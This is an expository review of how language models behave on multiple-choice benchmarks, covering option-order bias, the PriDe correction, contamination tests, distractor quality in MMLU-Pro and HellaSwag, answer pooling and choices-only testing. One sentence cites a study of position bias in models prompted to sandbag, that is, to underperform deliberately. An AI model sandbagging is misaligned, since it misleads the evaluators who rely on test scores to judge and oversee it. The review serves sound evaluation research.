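A model's uncertainty explains which of its answers change easily when the options are shuffled, but not which letter it switches to. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, moved the correct option in every MMLU question to the same letter, testing each of the four letters in turn. Llama-30B scored 68.2% when the correct option was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5-Turbo did best with C (74.2%) and worst with D (60.9%).

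To separate label bias from position bias, the researchers made two further changes:

- They scrambled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. Any letter could then stand in any place, and a remaining preference for a letter had to be label bias.
- They removed the letters and asked the model to choose the text of an option. Only position bias could then remain.

Zheng and colleagues measured the bias by calculating accuracy separately for questions whose correct option is A, B, C or D, then taking the standard deviation of the four figures. For GPT-3.5-Turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points normally, 5.1 with scrambled letters and 1.0 without letters. They concluded that label bias is a primary cause of the overall bias and that position bias is weaker and less regular.

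The results for other models were more mixed. Llama-30B and Falcon-40B still had a strong bias without letters, and Llama-2-70B's bias on MMLU rose slightly. Removing the letters also changed how open models were scored, from comparing the probabilities of letters to comparing the probabilities of whole options, which may account for some of the difference.

In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) shuffled the answer options given to 11 models. Bias toward particular options rose in some models and fell in others, and the results varied too much to rule out position bias. They then replaced the labels A to D with rare symbols that have no natural order. The models still favoured some options over others, and the bias changed unpredictably when the researchers shuffled only the symbols or only the option texts.

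Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, tested the two biases separately by asking each question twice and counting how often the chosen option changed. For the Canberra item, their second versions would look like this:

| Test | Second version of the list |
|---|---|
| Letters only | D Sydney, C Canberra, B Melbourne, A Perth |
| Order only | D Perth, C Melbourne, B Canberra, A Sydney |
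| Both | A Perth, B Melbourne, C Canberra, D Sydney |

PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 were more sensitive to the order of the options than to their letters in 17 of 18 comparisons. On MMLU, Gemini Pro changed 19% of its answers when only the letters moved, 32% when only the order changed and 36% when both changed. The three Llama 2 models showed no consistent pattern.

This result need not contradict the seemingly opposite finding by Zheng and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Wei and colleagues counted changed answers, while Zheng and colleagues measured how much accuracy varies with the letter of the correct answer, which also depends on where the changed answers go.

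Ok and colleagues worked out how the two are related. They ask each question once per rotation of its options. If a model keeps choosing Canberra, its four answers fall once on each letter. Only questions with changing answers can make the totals uneven, so

unevenness of the letter totals = flip rate × skew

The flip rate is the share of questions whose chosen option changes, and the skew is the standard deviation of the letter shares among those questions. If A receives 40% of the answers on the 20% of questions that flip, and 25% on the rest, it receives 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 40% = 28% overall. A strong preference for one letter on the uncertain questions therefore looks mild in the totals. Letters may cause most of the skew while order causes most of the flips, in which case both papers would be right about what they measured.

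Neither explanation is complete. *Consider, Then Choose*, a study from October 2026, shuffled the options in 20-option questions in two ways. It moved either only the three options that the model considered plausible or only the other 17.

| Options moved | Answers changed, Qwen3-8B | Answers changed, Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17.8% | 11.0% |
| Only the plausible ones | 14.0% | 7.2% |
| Only the others | 15.3% | 6.0% |

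In the last row, every plausible option kept its letter and position, so a preference for certain letters or positions among those options can't have caused the changes. Rearranging the options that the model had almost ruled out was enough to change its answer.

### Correcting for a letter preference with PriDe

Asking every question in all four rotations and averaging the results cancels much of the bias, but it costs four times as much. Zheng and colleagues proposed a cheaper correction, PriDe, which estimates a model's preference for each letter from a small sample. It assumes that

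P(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × belief(option at that letter)

The prior is the model's preference for a letter regardless of which option it labels, and the belief is the probability the model assigns to an option regardless of its position. The method also assumes that neither depends on the order of the options. Each letter has a fixed place in the list, so the prior includes both label bias and position bias, and PriDe does not need to separate them.

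Suppose a model's prior is 40% for A, 30% for B, 20% for C and 10% for D, and that it believes in Canberra at 50%, Sydney at 30%, and Melbourne and Perth at 10% each. The researchers can't see these figures. They see only the probabilities of the letters in each rotation:

| Order of the options, A to D | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne, Perth | 40.0% | 50.0% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
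| Perth, Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne | 16.7% | 37.5% | 41.7% | 4.2% |
| Melbourne, Perth, Sydney, Canberra | 22.2% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 27.8% |
| Canberra, Melbourne, Perth, Sydney | 71.4% | 10.7% | 7.1% | 10.7% |

In the third row the model picks Sydney, because Canberra has landed on its least favoured letter.

The next step is to average the logarithms of each column. Every city appears once under every letter, so the beliefs add the same amount to all four averages, and any difference between the averages comes from the prior. Undoing the logarithm gives 32.1% for A, 24.1% for B, 16.0% for C and 8.0% for D. These add up to about 80%, and rescaling them to total 100% recovers the prior of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

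PriDe repeats this for the sampled questions, often 5% of the test, and averages the priors. It runs the model only once on each remaining question and divides the option probabilities by the average prior. Suppose the average prior is 40% for A, 30% for B, 20% for C and 10% for D, and on a new question the model gives them 40%, 15%, 20% and 25%. Dividing gives 1, 0.5, 1 and 2.5, which rescale to 20%, 10%, 20% and 50%, so the answer changes from A to D. With a 5% sample and four options, PriDe takes 1.15 times as many runs as an ordinary test.

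In tests by Ok and colleagues, accuracy varied by an average of 16.7 points depending on which letter held the correct option. PriDe reduced this to 9.6 points, but reordering the options still changed the answers to about as many questions as before. A real model's preferences vary from question to question, so correcting for a single average prior can't remove them all.

Ok and colleagues compared PriDe with a method from Wei and colleagues that asks each question in one order and its reverse, then multiplies the two probabilities of each option. This method removed about a third of the flips and cut the variation to 8.2 points. However, the models became more stable partly by settling on the wrong option. The share of questions they got wrong in every rotation rose by 6.2 points, while accuracy rose by only 2.8.

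### Effects on leaderboards

Order matters most to people who use a benchmark to choose between models. Alzahrani and colleagues shuffled the options in three MMLU subjects that they had checked by hand for options referring to each other. Five of the 11 models changed rank. Yi-6B fell from third to ninth, and Llama-2-13B-chat rose from joint ninth to fifth. (The paper gives Yi-6B's fall as five places, but its own table shows six.)

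Some of the changes in rank were probably noise. The ranks are based on only about 300 questions, so an accuracy of 40% has a standard error of nearly three points, and after the shuffle the models in fourth, fifth and sixth place were within 0.6 points of each other.

The same researchers also moved every correct option in the full MMLU to the same letter. Llama-2-7B, the weakest of the 11 models with 41.8% in the original order, scored 66.4% when the correct option was always A, which put it in first place, just ahead of Yi-34B. Of the 55 pairs of models, 15 swapped ranks when the correct option was always A, and four did when it was always D.

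Reordering can affect rankings even when it is less extreme than placing every correct option at A. Ok and colleagues found that 15.4% of model pairs swapped ranks across the rotations of a benchmark. PriDe left that share unchanged, whereas combining each order with its reverse lowered it to 10.6%. A ranking based on a single order is therefore unreliable for models with similar scores.

### Habit, memory or uncertainty

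Researchers can distinguish three causes of order effects by looking at different comparisons:

| Cause | Result to look for |
|---|---|
| A habit of favouring a letter or place | Accuracy depends on where the correct option sits |
| Memory of the published item | Accuracy in the original order is higher than the average over other orders |
| Plain uncertainty | Individual answers change, but average accuracy does not |

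All three can occur in the same model. A habit can also look like memory if the published answer key is uneven. For example, a model that favours C scores higher on the original order if C is correct unusually often in it. A habit doesn't have to come from ordinary training either. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes a position bias in models instructed to underperform.

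A single random shuffle is a poor test of a model's habit of favoring certain letters, because it spreads the correct options over all the letters and the gains cancel the losses. Llama-30B's accuracy varied by 27 points depending on which letter was correct, but its average over the four letters was 53.4%, almost the same as its 53.1% in the original order. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, both figures were 67.2%.

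A drop in accuracy after a random shuffle is better evidence of memory. In *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024) found that every model they tested lost accuracy on shuffled MMLU, by varying amounts. Part of the loss could come from options such as "both A and B", which can become incorrect when the order changes. On the subjects that Alzahrani and colleagues had checked for such options, seven models lost accuracy and four gained, and the average change was −1.9 points.

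In their results on the full MMLU, accuracy averaged over the four positions of the correct option was lower than in the original order for ten of the 11 models, but never by more than three points. The other model, Yi-6B, gained one point. Alzahrani and colleagues had suggested that Yi-6B's large drops in rank might come from overfitting to the style of the benchmark. Memory of the original order probably did not cause those drops.

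Even a perfectly stable score doesn't rule out contamination, because a model that has memorised "Canberra" will find it anywhere on the list.

Some contamination tests measure the probability of the text instead of the accuracy of the answers. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes a method that computes the probability a model assigns to an item with its options in each possible order. If the published order is the most probable, the model may have memorised the item. With four options, this happens by chance once in 24 items, so one match is weak evidence. Published options may also follow a natural sequence, such as ascending numbers, and a model could assign that order a higher probability even if the item was not in its training data. Computing all 24 orders takes a lot of computation, so the paper also tests a version that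 drops orders with nearly identical results.

An older method, from *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023), shuffles the order of the questions instead of the options. It checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the published order than to the average shuffled one. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) tried this method on models deliberately trained on test questions or their translations, and the method failed to detect most of them. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

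### Newer models

The effect of order on average accuracy seems to have shrunk in the strongest models, but it has not disappeared. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) tested models on 899 questions from Chilean teacher exams, swapping the correct option into each of the four positions in turn. Some models did worse when it was at D, although the average over the four positions was very close to the result in the original order. Like an ordinary shuffle, the swap can't show whether these models avoided the letter D or the last position.

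Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, shuffled the options in five-option questions from the US law school admission test and found no meaningful difference in the performance of eight reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Part of the reason may be that the stronger models made too few errors for their answers to flip often. If a model's answer to a question flips between orders, at least one of its answers must be wrong, so the flip rate can't exceed the number of options times the error rate. GPT-5 scored 98.8% on a set of 1,037 questions in the original order. If it kept that accuracy over all five rotations, its answers could flip on at most 6% of the questions.

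High scores can hide position bias. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Tamba that tested four commercial models on every order of the options and could detect position bias only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%.

Some results in a November 2026 study of video questions fall inside that range. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) shuffled the options of six benchmarks for Gemini 3.6 Flash, and its accuracy changed by at most 1.3 points. On the hardest benchmark it went from 68.2% to 68.3%, so near-perfect scores can't explain the stability. Replacing the option letters with digits made just as little difference.

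Piercy and colleagues do not treat this as proof that order has no effect. They had decided in advance to count a difference as negligible if its 95% interval lay within two points of zero, and only three of the six intervals for shuffling did. They used an ordinary shuffle, which would have missed the 27-point swing in Llama-30B. The result is good evidence that the model did not rely on memory of the original order, but weaker evidence that it did not favor certain positions or often change its answer when the order changed. The model may also have used other shortcuts, since it scored above chance even without the video.

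A model's preference for certain positions is easier to find in questions without a clear right answer. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) asked models how they would act in nuclear crises and randomized the order of the five options each time. In the escalation scenarios, Claude chose the first option 22.1% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if position had no effect. This difference is statistically significant because there were 29,580 answers, but it is so small that it would rarely change a test's outcome.

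Smaller open models can have stronger position preferences. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested models that graded texts by choosing a score from a list. GPT-OSS-20B favoured scores near the top of the list, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-27B favoured scores near the bottom, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B chose almost evenly. These results and the changed answers of Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B suggest that researchers should still test several orders when they compare small models or use a model as a grader.

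## Adding distractors and making them harder

Shuffling keeps the same wrong options. Researchers can also make an item harder by adding distractors or making the existing ones more tempting.

A good distractor often matches a common mistake, as Sydney does in the Canberra item. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, describe a physics item about finding the focal length in water of a lens whose focal length in air is 10 inches. The correct option is 35.2 inches. GPT-4o used the wrong formula and got 26.5, which was not an option, so it picked the nearest one, 25.2. Without a distractor close to its result, it might have detected the mistake.

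Extra distractors also make lucky guesses less likely, but in practice only if they are plausible. If the Canberra item also listed Paris, Tokyo and four other foreign cities, a model that could rule out the foreign cities would still be choosing among the original four options.

### From MMLU to MMLU-Pro

In early 2024 the leading models were all scoring around 86% or 87% on MMLU, too close together to rank with confidence. Wang and colleagues built MMLU-Pro to spread them out again:

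1. They gave MMLU to eight small models and removed the 5,886 questions that more than four of them answered correctly, about 42% of the total.
2. They added questions from a science and engineering website and from two sets of university-level problems. These make up 43% of the final 12,032 questions. Most came without options, so GPT-4-Turbo wrote three distractors for each.
3. GPT-4-Turbo then wrote six more distractors per question. Its prompt included the existing options and identified the correct one.
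4. Experts checked the questions and answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro looked for distractors that might be correct, and the experts removed those that were. That is why some questions have fewer than ten options.

Scores fell by 16 to 33 points. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how much of each drop comes from fewer lucky guesses, assuming that a model either can answer a question or picks an option at random.

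| Model, with chain of thought | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | Drop in points | Drop expected from less guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 72.6% | 16.1 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.5% | 63.7% | 22.8 | 2.7 |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.4% | 55.7% | 23.7 | 4.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 62.4% | 33.7% | 28.7 | 7.5 |

Fewer lucky guesses explain only a small part of the drop. The rest could come from the new distractors or the change in questions, and the published scores don't show how much each contributed. Gemma-7B was also one of the eight models that Wang and colleagues used to filter out easy questions, so the filter was especially likely to remove questions that Gemma-7B could answer.

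The same problem affects another of their findings. Chain of thought raised GPT-4o's score by 19.1 points on MMLU-Pro but by only 1.5 on MMLU, which they interpret as a sign that MMLU-Pro requires more reasoning. It probably does, but the added calculation problems could explain the difference even if the extra distractors had no effect.

MMLU-Pro is now close to saturated too. GPT-4o scored 53.5% on it in 2024 when it answered directly. When Eltahir and colleagues tested 11 models in September 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 89.8% with its extended reasoning turned off. One response is to add more distractors. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) introduces MMLU-Robust, which adds plausible options to MMLU-Pro's items in repeated rounds.

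### Options that give the answer away

New distractors can also make the correct option easier to spot. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, tested this by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the stem. They trained it on a benchmark's training questions, or on half of the test questions if it had none, and tested it on questions it had not seen.

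| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy without the stem | Chance-corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 0.83 |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 0.91 |

The raw scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro are almost the same, but the chance-corrected score is nearly twice as high on MMLU-Pro. Some MMLU-Pro items have fewer than ten options, so chance accuracy is slightly above 10%, but accounting for this hardly changes the result.

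Chandak and colleagues blame the use of language models to write options. In an original MMLU item, one exam-writer usually wrote all four options. In MMLU-Pro, the correct option may come from an exam and most of the distractors from GPT-4-Turbo, so a classifier can learn to recognise GPT-4-Turbo's style without learning the subject. If it could pick out all six added distractors in an item taken from MMLU, it would score 25% by guessing among the original four options. However, the researchers did not examine which cues the classifier used, and the two benchmarks also differ in their questions.

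*SuperGPQA* (2025) covers 285 graduate disciplines, and experts wrote its items with the help of language models. It expands on GPQA, whose designers took steps to avoid such cues, but the classifier still scored 34% on it.

HellaSwag shows more directly how a difference in authorship can reveal the answer. Models must choose which of four endings best continues a short text. The correct ending comes from the original text, and an early GPT model wrote the other three. One distractor is advice to improve a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". For *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash review all 10,042 public validation items. It found clearly implausible distractors in 85% of the items, and language errors in 24% of the correct endings and in at least one distractor in 69% of the items. The gap between 24% and 69%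 is less meaningful than it looks because each item has three distractors. If each distractor independently had a 24% chance of an error, about 56% of the items would have at least one.

PleIAs' *GoldenSwag* is a cleaned subset of about 1,530 HellaSwag items. Models score lower on it than on HellaSwag when simply prompted with the options, but the trained classifier did even better on it. Removing the cues that people notice evidently left others that a classifier could learn.

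### Why untrained models get less from the options

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, found nearly the opposite for MMLU-Pro. They asked 27 models to reason about the options without the stem, and did not train the models for this task. After correction for chance, nearly all the models without reasoning training did worse on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, and so did many of the reasoning models. The only two models that did better on MMLU-Pro were from Mistral.

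Both results can be right because training shows how much information about the answer the options contain, while prompting shows how much of that information a model can use without practice. An untrained model might look for the odd one out or try to guess the question, and six additional plausible options make both strategies harder. It may not recognize how GPT-4-Turbo's distractors differ from an examiner's answers, but a model can learn this from thousands of examples. Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro's options before training. Corrected for chance, that is about 0.14, compared with 0.34 after training.

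The results without training are more relevant to ordinary test scores, unless developers train their models on items made the same way. Neither experiment shows how often a model relies on these cues when it can also read the question. Raman and colleagues found that reasoning models could exploit MMLU-Pro's options more than other models could exploit MMLU's, so harder distractors may offer less protection as models improve.

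### Breaking the rules of item-writing

Teachers have long had rules for writing distractors, which should be plausible, fit the grammar of the stem and be clearly wrong. Balepur and colleagues built 19 such rules into BenchMarker, which uses language models to judge whether an item breaks them. One rule is to avoid "none of the above".

They ran it on up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. Every HellaSwag item broke at least two rules, and in seven benchmarks more than 90% of items broke at least two. Items from real student exams had fewer problems. SuperGPQA had the fewest problems among the benchmarks that did not come from exams, so a benchmark can follow the rules fairly well and still contain patterns that a trained classifier can use.

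The change from MMLU to MMLU-Pro appears to have made the distractors worse in two ways. The share of items with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with a distractor that was also correct rose from 10% to 22%. For example, one item asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The keyed answer is "zero", but one of the distractors is "does not change", so a model that picks it is marked wrong for a correct answer.

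BenchMarker's figures are estimates. For these rules, the best judge agreed with human annotators on 82% of the labels, while a judge that never reported a problem would have agreed on 74%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score also suggests that 22% may be too high. If 22% of the items had two correct options, a model that knew every answer and chose between the two at random would score about 89%, slightly less than Gemini did. Gemini could have scored higher by telling which of the two wordings was marked correct, but some of the reported errors are probably false alarms.

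Such errors can affect which model ranks first. When Balepur and colleagues removed from all 12 benchmarks the items that broke two or more rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first among ten models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from second to fourth.

### Items with two correct answers

*MMLU-Pro+* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and Khasahmadi, 2024) deliberately adds correct options to MMLU-Pro, where a second correct option is a flaw. It gives about two thirds of MMLU-Pro's items a new option of the form "Both X and Y are correct". Both statements are correct in 3,718 of these items, only one is correct in 2,124, and neither is correct in 2,029. GPT-4o wrote the extra correct statements.

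One item asks which number multiplied by 4 equals 36. The options include 9, 36/4 and "Both 9 and 36/4 are correct". Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview chose the last of these, while GPT-4o and three other models chose 9 and lost the point. These four had solved the problem but did not consider whether another option was also correct.

All six models scored lower than on MMLU-Pro. The paper reports that o1-preview had the smallest average drop, 7.5 points, but its drop was at least 7.7 points in every subject, so this can't be right. Weighting the subjects by size gives about 14 points, nearly the same as GPT-4o's 14.3. (This leaves out computer science, where the published drop is an obvious misprint.)

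The "both" option is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the researchers can distinguish judgement from a general tendency to choose it. They divided the number of times each model chose "both" correctly by the number of times it did so incorrectly. A model that always chose "both" would get a ratio of 0.9. Llama 3.1 405B got 2.8 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 10.3, so both models could to some extent tell good pairs from bad ones. But people checked only 100 items of each type, and any error in the extra statements GPT-4o wrote would make the answer key wrong.

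### Pooling the options of several questions

In September 2026, Eltahir and colleagues proposed a way to add distractors without writing new ones. Their method, answer pooling, takes several questions about the same text or topic and puts all their options in one shuffled list. The model has to match each question to an option and can use each option only once.

Suppose the Canberra item is paired with one about the capital of New Zealand, with the options Auckland, Wellington, Christchurch and Hamilton. The model now sees two questions and eight cities. The chance of guessing both answers falls from 1 in 16 to 1 in 56, because there are eight choices for the first question and seven for the second. For N questions and M options in the pool, the chance is

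(M − N)! / M!

With five four-option questions, this is about 1 in 1.9 million, compared with 1 in 1,024 for separate items.

The researchers tested 18 models on eight benchmarks, and pooling lowered accuracy for every combination of model and benchmark they tested. The table shows results for five models on MMLU-Pro and on QuALITY, which has questions about long articles.

| Model | QuALITY, separate | QuALITY, pooled | MMLU-Pro, separate | MMLU-Pro, pooled |
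|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 92.3% | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.6% | 87.3% | 77.6% | 72.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.3% | 74.6% | 72.5% | 51.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6% | 56.2% | 76.5% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% | 46.7% | 42.6% | 25.0% |

Eltahir and colleagues call the difference "elimination credit". They argue that a model that recognises the right answer should find it in either list, so any accuracy it loses must have come from ruling out the few wrong options in the original item. This assumes that no other option in the pool answers the question. Three language models checked this and found a possible second answer for 7.5% of the QuALITY questions.

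Pooling also lets researchers delete some of the correct options and allow the model to answer "none". The model can't tell which questions lost an option by counting, because all the questions share one list. With two of the five correct answers missing from each QuALITY group, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrongly chose an option for 17% of the unanswerable questions and Gemini 3.6 Flash for 28%. Seven of the eight open models did so for 87% to 100%. Even Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate was 31% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on medical questions with images.

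### Finer knowledge, less luck or a lost shortcut

Pooling keeps the questions the same, so its results are easier to interpret than the drop from MMLU to MMLU-Pro. The longer list lowered accuracy only when it contained plausible wrong options. On QuALITY, five open models averaged 76% on the separate items and 60% with the normal pool, but 84% when Eltahir and colleagues replaced every wrong option with a correct answer from an unrelated group.

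Fewer lucky guesses explain some of the loss. Pooling lowered Qwen2.5-7B's QuALITY score by 24 points, but the drop would have been about 8 points if the model either knew an answer or guessed at random.

Elimination credit doesn't fully explain the rest. With 20 options to choose from, models still chose one of the question's original four 82% to 97% of the time. At most 18% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers therefore came from other questions, too few to account for a 24-point loss. It must also have become worse at choosing among the original four. Matching five questions at once may be harder when many of the options are tempting.

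If pooling removed shortcuts that let models skip the article, then taking the article away should lower pooled scores more than ordinary ones. When the researchers did this, accuracy on QuALITY, averaged over eight models, fell by 56% with separate items and by 49% with pooled ones. The other questions in a group may reveal some of the article's content, which would help a model that can't read it. But the result gives no sign that pooling made the models rely more on the text, so the lower scores under pooling are better evidence that it made the choice harder than that it removed a shortcut.

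## Withholding the question or the options

Removing the article from the pooled questions showed how much a model could answer without reading it. Researchers can run a similar check on any item by hiding its stem (a choices-only test) or its options (free response). The results help to interpret every other alteration because they show how much the unaltered options contribute.

As with the medical items, a free-response score helps show whether a model that does not choose a correct NOTA option lacks the knowledge or fails to reject the wrong options. A choices-only score shows whether 25% is a fair baseline for four-option items. If a model scores 85% on ordinary items and 50% when shown only the options, cues in the options may account for part of the 85%, and replacing the correct option with NOTA can remove those cues.

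### Answering without the question

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models only the lettered options, after a few solved examples in the same form. The items came from MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC (a set of school science questions). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, the model did significantly better than a program that always picks the most common correct letter. The largest margin was 33 points, for Llama 2 70B, which scored 58.5% on HellaSwag.

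To test whether the models had memorised the items, the researchers wrote three prompts that kept the stem but made the options useless. One repeated the correct option under all four letters, one left the options blank, and one removed them. A model could do well only if it had memorised the correct letter, and the scores beat the baseline only once, by a small margin. But these prompts can't detect whether a model has memorised the answer's wording. A model that had memorised "Canberra" as a correct answer could pick it from a list of cities without seeing the question, and still fail all three prompts.

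The researchers next tested whether some options look right by themselves. They had the models judge each option separately as true or false, and gave half a mark if a model accepted the correct option and one distractor. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all four options together, so they seem to have compared the options with each other. Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with single options on HellaSwag, which makes sense because so many of its distractors are implausible.

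A model might also infer the question from the options. Balepur and colleagues asked the models to write a question that fitted the options and then answer it. Accuracy on ARC and MMLU was about the same as with the choices-only prompt. They then checked 50 ARC cases in which Llama 2 chose the correct option. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the invented question, and 42% of those 43 questions meant the same as the hidden one. In 50 cases where Llama 2 chose wrongly, none of the invented questions matched the hidden one. Guessing the question therefore explains some of the choices-only success but leaves much of it unexplained.

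### Guessing the question with newer models

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, October 2025) repeated the test on 12 newer models, with 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. Every model scored well above chance without seeing the question. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, or 0.41 after correction for chance.

Reasoning before answering helped less when the question was missing. It significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when models saw both the question and the options, but in only 15 when they saw the options alone. Setting GPT-5 mini to reason for longer barely improved its options-only score. The models also kept guessing when they could decline to answer. Adding "I don't know" as a fifth option lowered GPT-5 mini's score on ARC only from 52.9% to 48.5%.

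On SuperGPQA, the hardest of the three benchmarks, GPT-5 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R did almost as well without the question as with it when they answered directly. Their ordinary scores could therefore have come largely from the options. The gap between the two scores widened when the models reasoned first, which suggests that they then used the question more.

To see how models chose answers without seeing the question, one researcher read 180 reasoning texts on ARC items from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 235B, and sorted them by strategy. A second researcher independently labelled 20 of them, with 93% agreement.

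| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | Every living thing needs energy to survive, so that option is true |
| Rejecting false options | Spiders eat insects, not grass |
| Finding a pattern | Three of the options are non-renewable resources |
| Guessing the question | It probably asks how to get reliable results |
| Using a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

In cases where a model tried to guess the question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU when it chose the correct answer, but only 9% and 13% when it chose a wrong one. Trying to guess the question did not predict a correct answer on either benchmark. Using shallow cues was the only strategy clearly linked to the result, and it was associated with wrong answers on ARC.

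The contrast between 83% and 9% looks like strong evidence that a good guess at the question leads to the right answer, but the causation could also run the other way. A model might pick an option for some other reason and then write a question to suit it. If that option happened to be correct, the question would often resemble the original.

### When a correct guess counts as reasoning

In the BenchMarker paper, Balepur and colleagues give an example whose options include styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could take a shortcut and pick the can because it is the only drink. It could also infer that the question is about recycling and answer from what it has learned about that topic. It would then be applying the knowledge that the item was meant to test, after the extra work of inferring the question.

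BenchMarker therefore counts an item as having a shortcut only if models answer it correctly without the stem and fail to guess the question. This criterion lowers the share of items counted as having a shortcut from 83% to 6% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions.

That fall may make the benchmark look better than it is. BenchMarker also found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online, so a model could have recalled some of the hidden questions instead of inferring them. Recall is also possible in the 2025 study, although none of the guessed questions exactly matched the original wording. Even if a model did infer the question, that wouldn't make the item a good test, because a geography exam, for example, should not reward skill at guessing what examiners ask.

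The argument also depends on whether the reasoning text reflects how the model chose. Balepur and colleagues ran three checks:

- Models mostly kept the same answer when they reasoned first, so reasoning did not completely change their behaviour. They could still have reached that answer by a different route.
- GPT-5 could predict a model's chosen option from its reasoning text more than 90% of the time. A justification invented after the choice would pass this check too.
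- The researchers altered the options of 42 items, for instance by duplicating the correct option or replacing it with a nonsensical one such as "banana". The models always changed their answer or mentioned the alteration. Such changes are hard to miss, so this says little about subtle cues such as an option's length or style.

The researchers treat the text as "soft evidence" for these reasons, but one of their examples gives firmer evidence. An ARC item asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the stem, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the engine and stated in its reasoning text that the other options belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini picked the glass bottle. Its move away from the right answer was predictable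 from its stated reason, because a gas stove also belongs in a kitchen. This is a single item, but researchers could test other stated reasons in the same way.

### Recognising the option that is true

A model can sometimes identify the correct option without the question because only that option is true. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, studied 11,990 items from an exam for Ukrainian judges. One item asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is to perform "minor everyday transactions", while a distractor has "various" in place of "minor". A model that has learned the civil code can tell that only the first is legal language, so it doesn't need to see the stem or guess what it was.

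Ovcharov tried to remove such items by dropping those that Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly without the stem in at least five of eight random orders. On the 8,128 items that remained, Haiku scored 20.4% without the stem and GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%.

A high score can also come from a position preference. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without the stem, but it chose A 92% of the time, and A was correct on 29% of the items. Ovcharov therefore calculated the score each model would get from its letter preferences alone and subtracted it from the model's actual score. The difference was 26.5 points for GPT-5.6, 24.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.5 for GPT-5.4 and 8.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was at most 3.1 points for the other 14 models not used in the filtering.

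A second method, which Ovcharov applied to three models, places the correct option under each letter in turn. If a model ignores the content of the options, its accuracy with the correct option at A is the rate at which it chooses A, and likewise for the other letters. The four accuracies must then add up to 100%. For GPT-5.6 they added up to 201%, an average of about 50%, so it was using the content.

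The exam has been public since July 2024, so Ovcharov also looked for signs that models had memorized it by hiding one distractor and asking them to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came very close to the original wording on 8.6% of items. It was no better at answering those items without the stem, but the confidence interval ran from 20 points worse to 14 points better, so a moderate effect can't be ruled out.

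On LEXam, another legal benchmark, choices-only accuracy was at chance. Its options were combinations such as "i and iii" that referred to statements in the stem, so the options alone contained nothing to recognise.

### Reasoning before and after seeing the options

Hiding the options instead of the stem shows whether a model can produce an answer without choices to pick from. In July 2025, Raman and colleagues compared questions with and without options on 27 models and 15 benchmarks, after removing stems such as "Which of the following". In one condition, the models saw the options and then reasoned. In another, they reasoned and answered without options. In a third, they reasoned without options, then saw them and had to pick a letter immediately. The third condition separates reasoning from selection because the models see the options too late to use them in their reasoning.

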